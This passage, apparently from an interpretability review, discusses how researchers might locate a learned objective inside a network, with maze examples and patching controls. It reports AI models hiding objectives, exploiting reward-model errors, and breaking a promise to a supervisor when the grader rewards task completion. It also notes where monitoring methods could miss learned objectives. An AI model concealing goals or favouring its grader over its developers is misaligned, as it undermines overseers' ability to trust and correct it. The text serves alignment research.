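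Another test is whether directions found in one model work in another. Directions from one model family could change the behaviour of another, but could not specifically control its misalignment. Transfer seems to work better between models with more in common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. The paper proposes that they converge because the direction belongs to a persona, a kind of character the model can take on. The model would already represent this persona before it learns to misbehave. To test this, the paper extracts the persona from the model before the harmful training, intervenes on it, and compares the results with matched random controls.

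If this account is right, the direction represents a certain kind of character, and the harmful training mainly makes the model use that direction more. Finding the direction would then show little about what the training added. Its consistency across models would also be weaker evidence that the models learned the same objective, since it could come from their common starting point.

A single direction seems to leave out much of what emergent misalignment training changes in a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that this training strengthens or weakens most. Most seemed unrelated to alignment and instead tracked things like the structure of the prompt. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger in every model, while features for refusal, empathy and the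 assistant's identity became weaker. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. *Centered Ablation* (2026) recounts that researchers similarly first described refusal as one direction and later as several.

### Hidden objectives and unusually visible traces

The closest match to a learned objective in a language model is one that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained into it. They trained the model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, networks that score answers in place of human raters, and to conceal that it does so. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others could test their methods on it.

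In an audit like this, the investigator tries to identify the model's objective, and can do so without locating it in the network. They might notice a suspicious pattern in the model's answers, for example, and confirm it with further questions. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and uses an automated investigator. Tools that examine the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. Hidden behaviours were also easier to discover when the researchers had planted them by training the models on documents rather than on examples of the behaviour.

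Deliberately built models may also make objectives look more localized than they ordinarily are. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each of which had learned one narrow thing, such as false facts about baking or how to hide a secret word. They trained the 20 models with false beliefs themselves and took the other 13, including six with emergent misalignment, from earlier work. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference in one middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.

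This difference often revealed what the training was about, even though the text was unrelated to it. When researchers translated the difference into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top words were relevant, depending on the model. Adding it to the activations made the model write text resembling its training data. An automated investigator that could see these results and ask five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91 percent of the models. With 50 questions but no access to the activations, it identified the subject in 39 percent.

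To test whether the models use this difference, Minder and colleagues replaced the activation along its direction with the value from the original model. This made the models worse at predicting their narrow training data. As a control, they did the same with differences between random pairs of activations, which had almost no effect. In two of the three models, the replacement also improved predictions of ordinary text. The likely explanation is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by adding a constant signal for baking to everything it processes.

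Such a signal is readable, the model uses it, and it lies along a single direction at each position. But it represents the subject of the training rather than an objective the model pursues. The same problem could affect measurements of emergent misalignment, because a direction found in a model trained only on risky financial advice may partly represent finance.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace substantially, even with one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of both, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. This might mean that the models had learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, belief in the false facts also weakened when the trace disappeared at the lowest proportion of unrelated text. The two other models kept more of their false beliefs as the trace shrank, so a weaker trace doesn't always mean weaker learning.

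Minder and colleagues also looked for traces of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found few or none. A monitoring method that finds planted objectives from a constant direction in one middle layer could therefore miss an objective the model learned in such training, even if that objective affects its behaviour as much as a planted one would.

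## What a localization claim about a learned objective must show

Researchers have found maps and plans in networks that solve mazes and puzzles, but they haven't found the goal that makes such a network take one route over another. One difficulty is deciding what would count as finding it.

"The goal is in layer 8" is too vague to test. As with any representation, a testable claim names the unit, the basis, the site and the range of inputs. It also needs a high-level causal model in which the objective ranks outcomes and so selects actions:

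action = the a with the highest U(outcome of a, given B; G)

Here B is what the network represents about its surroundings, G is the objective, and U is the score G gives an outcome. Arghal and colleagues point out why B is necessary: an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken map. They therefore also judged their grid agent's moves against the map decoded from its activations.

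An objective is harder to locate than a fact. Researchers can test a fact with a few prompts that share one right answer, but an agent with a single objective can turn left in one maze and right in the next. An ordinary interchange intervention also cannot detect an objective that never changes, because the base and source runs contain the same value and copying it has no effect. Researchers need inputs that switch the network between objectives, or two versions of the network with different objectives.

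### Explicit and implicit objectives

The system may also have no variable that represents an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. This is a property of internal structure, so behaviour alone can't establish it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

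Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a network uses in its search from its "behavioural objective", which an ideal observer would infer from its choices. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap. Only the objective used in search gives researchers a variable to locate. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

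The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defends the opposing view, which it calls goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and "goal" is a label for the resulting pattern of behaviour. The essay gives a reason to doubt that training produces a separate "goal slot" whose contents someone could swap. A network with such a slot would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and it couldn't specialize as much.

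The cost argument is reasonable for a network that does only one thing, but weaker for a language model that follows instructions, because that model already has to pursue different goals in different conversations.

Experiments can help decide between the two views. Suppose an agent heads for red objects in four kinds of maze. If its choices depend on a shared variable, one intervention on that variable should redirect the agent in all four, including kinds of maze the researchers didn't use to find the intervention. If the agent has four separate rules, the researchers will have to change each one. The rules may still have locations, as the path-extending weights in the Sokoban network do.

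### Inputs on which the candidate goals disagree

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior in the training mazes is consistent with both. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing the agent in a maze with a blue door at one end and a red chair at the other.

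One can always add another condition to a goal, so there are always further candidates for the learned objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese has the goal of eating this piece or any piece, and whether cheese it could eat only tomorrow would do. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. A localization claim is compatible with this conclusion if it is modest enough. For example, researchers can claim that a site distinguishes "door" from "red" in the tested mazes and leave finer distinctions open.

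Inputs that separate the candidate objectives are harder to find for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do what their developers want or what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as it rewards what the developers want, both objectives lead to the same behaviour.

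The researchers separated them by changing what the model believes. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Each document set has to cover both parties because, in earlier trials with documents about only one, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

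They then measured the rate R of some behaviour f in both copies and calculated a gap:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, developers don't) − logit R(developers prefer f, grader doesn't)

The logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds, log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both come from a training run without safety training.

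| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the documents may not have changed the model's behaviour.

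This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, but it doesn't show where in the network that dependence arises. Copying activations between the two trained copies wouldn't show this either. The copies differ in a belief about the grader, so patching would locate that belief rather than the objective, which is whatever makes the belief affect the choice.

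To locate the objective, researchers would have to find a site where an intervention changes the gap. Suppose silencing a site in the late checkpoint lowered the two rates from 87 and 9 percent to 60 and 2 percent. The model would break fewer promises, but the gap in log-odds would still be about 4.3, so the site would affect honesty in general without making the model less sensitive to the grader.

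### Distinguishing a goal from a move or a map

Even with the right inputs, a successful patch may copy something other than the goal. For example, a hypothetical agent might head for doors when the floor is grey and for red objects when the floor is white. The base maze has a grey floor, a blue door on the left and a red chair on the right, so the agent turns left. The table shows which way the agent should turn after researchers copy a site's activations from each of three source mazes, depending on what the site holds.

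| What the site holds | White floor, same layout | White floor, objects swapped | Grey floor, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Right | Right | Left |
| The chosen move | Right | Left | Right |
| The door's location | Left | Right | Right |

Copying activity from the first source maze can't show whether a site holds a goal or a move. Only copying the goal gives "right, right, left". If a site holds both the goal and the whole map, copying everything in it reproduces the source run's choice, just as copying the move would. Researchers then have to isolate a subspace before they can test for the goal.

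The site could also hold only the colour of the floor, which would give the same three results as the goal. A second trigger for the goal would help distinguish the two. If a lamp also makes the agent head for red objects, the test is to copy the site's contents from a grey-floored maze with the lamp on to one with the lamp off. This should redirect the agent if the site holds the goal, but do nothing if it holds only the floor's colour.

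### Sufficient, necessary and specific

For the maze agent, the site is sufficient if copying its white-floor state into a grey-floor run sends the agent to the chair. To test necessity, researchers can copy the grey-floor state into a white-floor run. If the agent still heads for the chair, another part of the network also carries the goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases. For an objective, these can be the cases that matter most, such as a task nobody is supervising.

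A site can pass both tests without being specific to the objective. *Case Study*, an audit of the claim that language models store facts in particular MLP layers, finds good evidence that these layers affect recall but weak evidence that they store individual facts. For example, editing one fact about the Eiffel Tower can corrupt other facts about it. The layers might instead process the subject of the sentence, in which case damaging them would affect everything the model recalls about the tower. *Case Study* gives causal tracing too much credit, though, in saying that it shows necessity, because tracing mainly tests sufficiency.

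The audit also requires a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. For the maze agent, silencing one site should disrupt the search for doors but not for red objects, and silencing another should do the opposite. Neither should make the agent walk into walls. If silencing a site makes the agent worse at everything, the site could be for vision or movement.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that probes can distinguish training environments that were easier for Claude Fable 5 to exploit from those that were harder. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings don't establish that the model's objective is to satisfy the grader. A model might represent its grader for many reasons, and the reward could also have fallen because steering made the model less competent. A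 test of specificity would compare the effect of steering on tasks where the grader's and developers' judgments differ with its effect on equally hard tasks where they match.

### A control that lacks only the variable

Whole-state patching (the basis of Tanyel and Ayvaz's check), random networks and equally optimized patches elsewhere are useful comparisons for a learned patch, but none shows whether the effect depends on the variable in the claim.

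Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control for this purpose:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of a matched control

The control goes through the same fitting procedure at the same site, but without information about the variable. Eftekharizadeh used this control to test whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often because of this sentence, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

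In Eftekharizadeh's most promising case, a learned direction predicted the expert's option almost perfectly. Intervening along it changed the model's predictions at the start of the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry did. Eftekharizadeh then ran a control that many studies would have skipped, fitting another direction after shuffling the labels so that it couldn't encode which option the expert had chosen. This shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

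For an objective, researchers could shuffle the "door" and "red" labels on the mazes, then repeat the whole search. They also have to check how far each patch moves the state, because two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes, depending on how much the base and source states differ along each direction. In a fourth model, Eftekharizadeh's learned direction beat its control on one measure, but the two moved the state by different amounts, so the result is hard to interpret.

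Eftekharizadeh also recommends choosing the site before looking at the effects of interventions, and testing the final method only once on held-out data. If researchers search 100 sites and report the best, even a useless method has 100 chances to look good. They can still search all 100 sites if they give the control the same 100 chances and compare the best result from each.

### What writes to the site and what reads it

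A site that holds an objective should receive information about whatever determines the objective, here the floor or the lamp. A later component should then combine the objective with the map to choose a move. Makelov and colleagues gave this kind of evidence for their direction in GPT-2's residual stream.

How a component combines its inputs can reveal an objective. Suppose a door and a red object are always on opposite sides. Let g be 1 if the goal is the door and −1 if it is the red object, and let x be 1 if the door is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. If a positive output means "left" and a negative output means "right", a component that outputs gx always chooses correctly.

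| Change to the reader's inputs | Output gx | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1, x = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Goal only | −1 | −2 |
| Layout only | −1 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The separate effects add up to −4, but the joint effect is 0, a difference of 4. A site that holds the chosen move wouldn't show this interaction with the layout, because the move already depends on the layout.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a general formula for this difference. If two connections change a component's input by small amounts Δm₁ and Δm₂, the interaction is approximately

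I ≈ Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

where Q contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that input. In the example, this gives (−2) × 1 × (−2) = 4, which is exact. Methods that give every connection its own score can miss such interactions. An objective that ranks outcomes will usually produce them, since the effect of changing the goal depends on which outcomes are available.

Researchers can confirm the route by patching the site while holding the reader's output at its value in the base run. The effect should then mostly disappear. If it doesn't, the patch works through some other component, and the proposed causal model is incomplete.

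### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An objective should also predict choices in situations other than those researchers used to find it. If the agent represents "red" as its goal, researchers can predict what it will do when a maze contains two red objects or none, and after a patch. They should write down these predictions before running the tests, and include cases where a simple rule such as "turn right on a white floor" would lead to a different choice.

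Locating an objective perfectly may not be enough to predict behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a hypothetical hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest risk. The objective is explicit and sits entirely in the classifier. But if N is small, the chosen plan depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. If N is huge, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating.

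The essay concludes that an inner objective may have little to do with the goals that best describe a system's behaviour. The example supports only the narrower claim that the objective doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Replacing the classifier with one that estimates cost would change which plan the system picks, and an interchange intervention would detect this. But to predict the choice, researchers also need to know which options the system considers and where its scores are wrong.

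Predictions also hold only for the kinds of situations researchers have tested them in. Højmark and colleagues define a model's tendency to please a grader relative to a particular range of inputs, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. The two would behave alike while a grader is present, so locating what they have in common wouldn't show what either would do without one.

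### When the search finds nothing

A search for a compact site can fail because it used the wrong basis or missed a non-linear code, so a failed search does not show that the objective is distributed. Eftekharizadeh's rule is that a failed test shows only that the claim is "not established" for the site, method and intervention strength tested.

To claim that an objective is distributed, researchers need positive evidence of how the parts share it. If several sites hold full copies, any one of them should be sufficient. If each site holds a share, adding sites should increase the effect step by step. The sizes of the smallest sufficient and necessary sets of sites help distinguish these cases. If different sites hold rules for different contexts, silencing one should change the agent's choices only in some kinds of maze.

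Researchers also need to know that their method would find a compact objective if one existed. They can check this with a positive control, a network in which they have planted such an objective.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits for such tests. For 85 of them, they started from a short program that a compiler can turn directly into a transformer. Compiled transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers used interchange interventions to train new transformers to follow the same program. Whenever they exchanged the heads assigned to a variable, they trained the network to give the output that the program would give after the same exchange.

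This training wasn't enough to confine the computation to the assigned heads. A network can respond correctly to every such exchange while other components also affect its output, so a developer who planted an objective in one head this way might get one that is more distributed than intended. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in output when they exchanged activations outside the circuit. Components outside the circuit then had little effect on the output when their activations were exchanged or replaced with averages. Setting them to zero still had an effect, so the circuit can be called known only for some kinds of intervention.

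Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more cases from another collection of programs, but only 8 passed their check that the trained network reproduced the program. They then trained a second network to predict which connections belong to a circuit and tested it on 16 held-out cases. Its median AUROC was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the connections.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good estimate of spread. Suppose a circuit has 10 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a method flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the other 990. That makes about 58 connections, nearly six times the true number, yet the method's AUROC could be above 0.92. To calibrate a claim about spread, researchers would have to plant the same objective in one component, then in two, four, eight and so on, and compare the method's count with the true one each time.

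The existing benchmarks don't go that far. InterpBench networks are tiny, each runs a single program, and their circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks. Testing distributed alignment search would require planted subspaces, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. But they also found unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. So a method can fail because of how the researchers planted the circuit.

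In the models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please a particular party, by contrast, the objective is known but its location isn't. A proper positive control would need both to be known. Even then, success would show only that the method can find the kind of objective that was planted, since Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

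### An invented example

Suppose researchers study the agent with the grey and white floors and suspect that one position in layer 5 holds its goal. All the numbers here are invented. The base and source mazes differ only in the floor. The score z is the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left". It is −4 on a grey floor and 6 on a white one, so the total effect T is 10.

| Intervention | Effect | z on the grey floor afterwards | Move |
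|---|---|---|---|
| Learned patch at the site | 0.8 T | 4 | Right |
| Whole-state patching at the site | 0.3 T | −1 | Left |
| Learned patches at other sites | 0.7 T | 3 | Right |

The same search on a copy of the agent with random weights finds a patch with an effect of only 0.1 T. The results support some weaker claims, but not the claim that the site holds 80 percent of the goal and that the random network rules out an artifact.

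| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patch at this site can redirect the agent | Yes, in the tested mazes | It changes the move from left to right |
| The site carries information that the agent uses to choose | Yes, if the uncertainty in 0.3 T excludes zero | Whole-state patching learns nothing |
| The site accounts for 80 percent of the choice | No | The network's own effect there is 0.3 T, and the other 0.5 T is excess |
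| The patch depends on what the agent learned | Not yet | With one random network, p can't be below 0.5 |
| The goal is only at this site | No | Copying the whole site produces less than a third of T |
| The goal is distributed over many sites | Not yet | The patches at other sites may also have an excess |
| The site holds the goal | Not yet | It might hold the floor's colour or the chosen move |

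The next step is to patch the whole state at the other sites. If this has almost no effect there, the 0.7 T is little evidence of where the agent carries the goal. If it has an effect of about 0.3 T at several of them, the agent probably uses more than one site. Those sites could still be passing the information from one to the next along a single route, so the researchers should compare sites within the same layer.

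They could also patch every position in layer 5 except the suspected one. Patching the whole layer has an effect of exactly T, so the difference between T and this result is what the site adds to the rest. An effect of 1.0 T would mean the other positions are enough and the site is redundant. An effect of 0.7 T would mean the site contributes a separate share of 0.3 T. An effect close to zero would mean that patching the other positions does little to change the agent's choice unless the site is patched too, and the site would be much more important than 0.3 T suggests.

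None of these results would distinguish the goal from the colour of the floor. To do that, the researchers would have to copy the site's activations from a run in a maze with a grey floor and the lamp on, then see whether the agent turns towards the chair.
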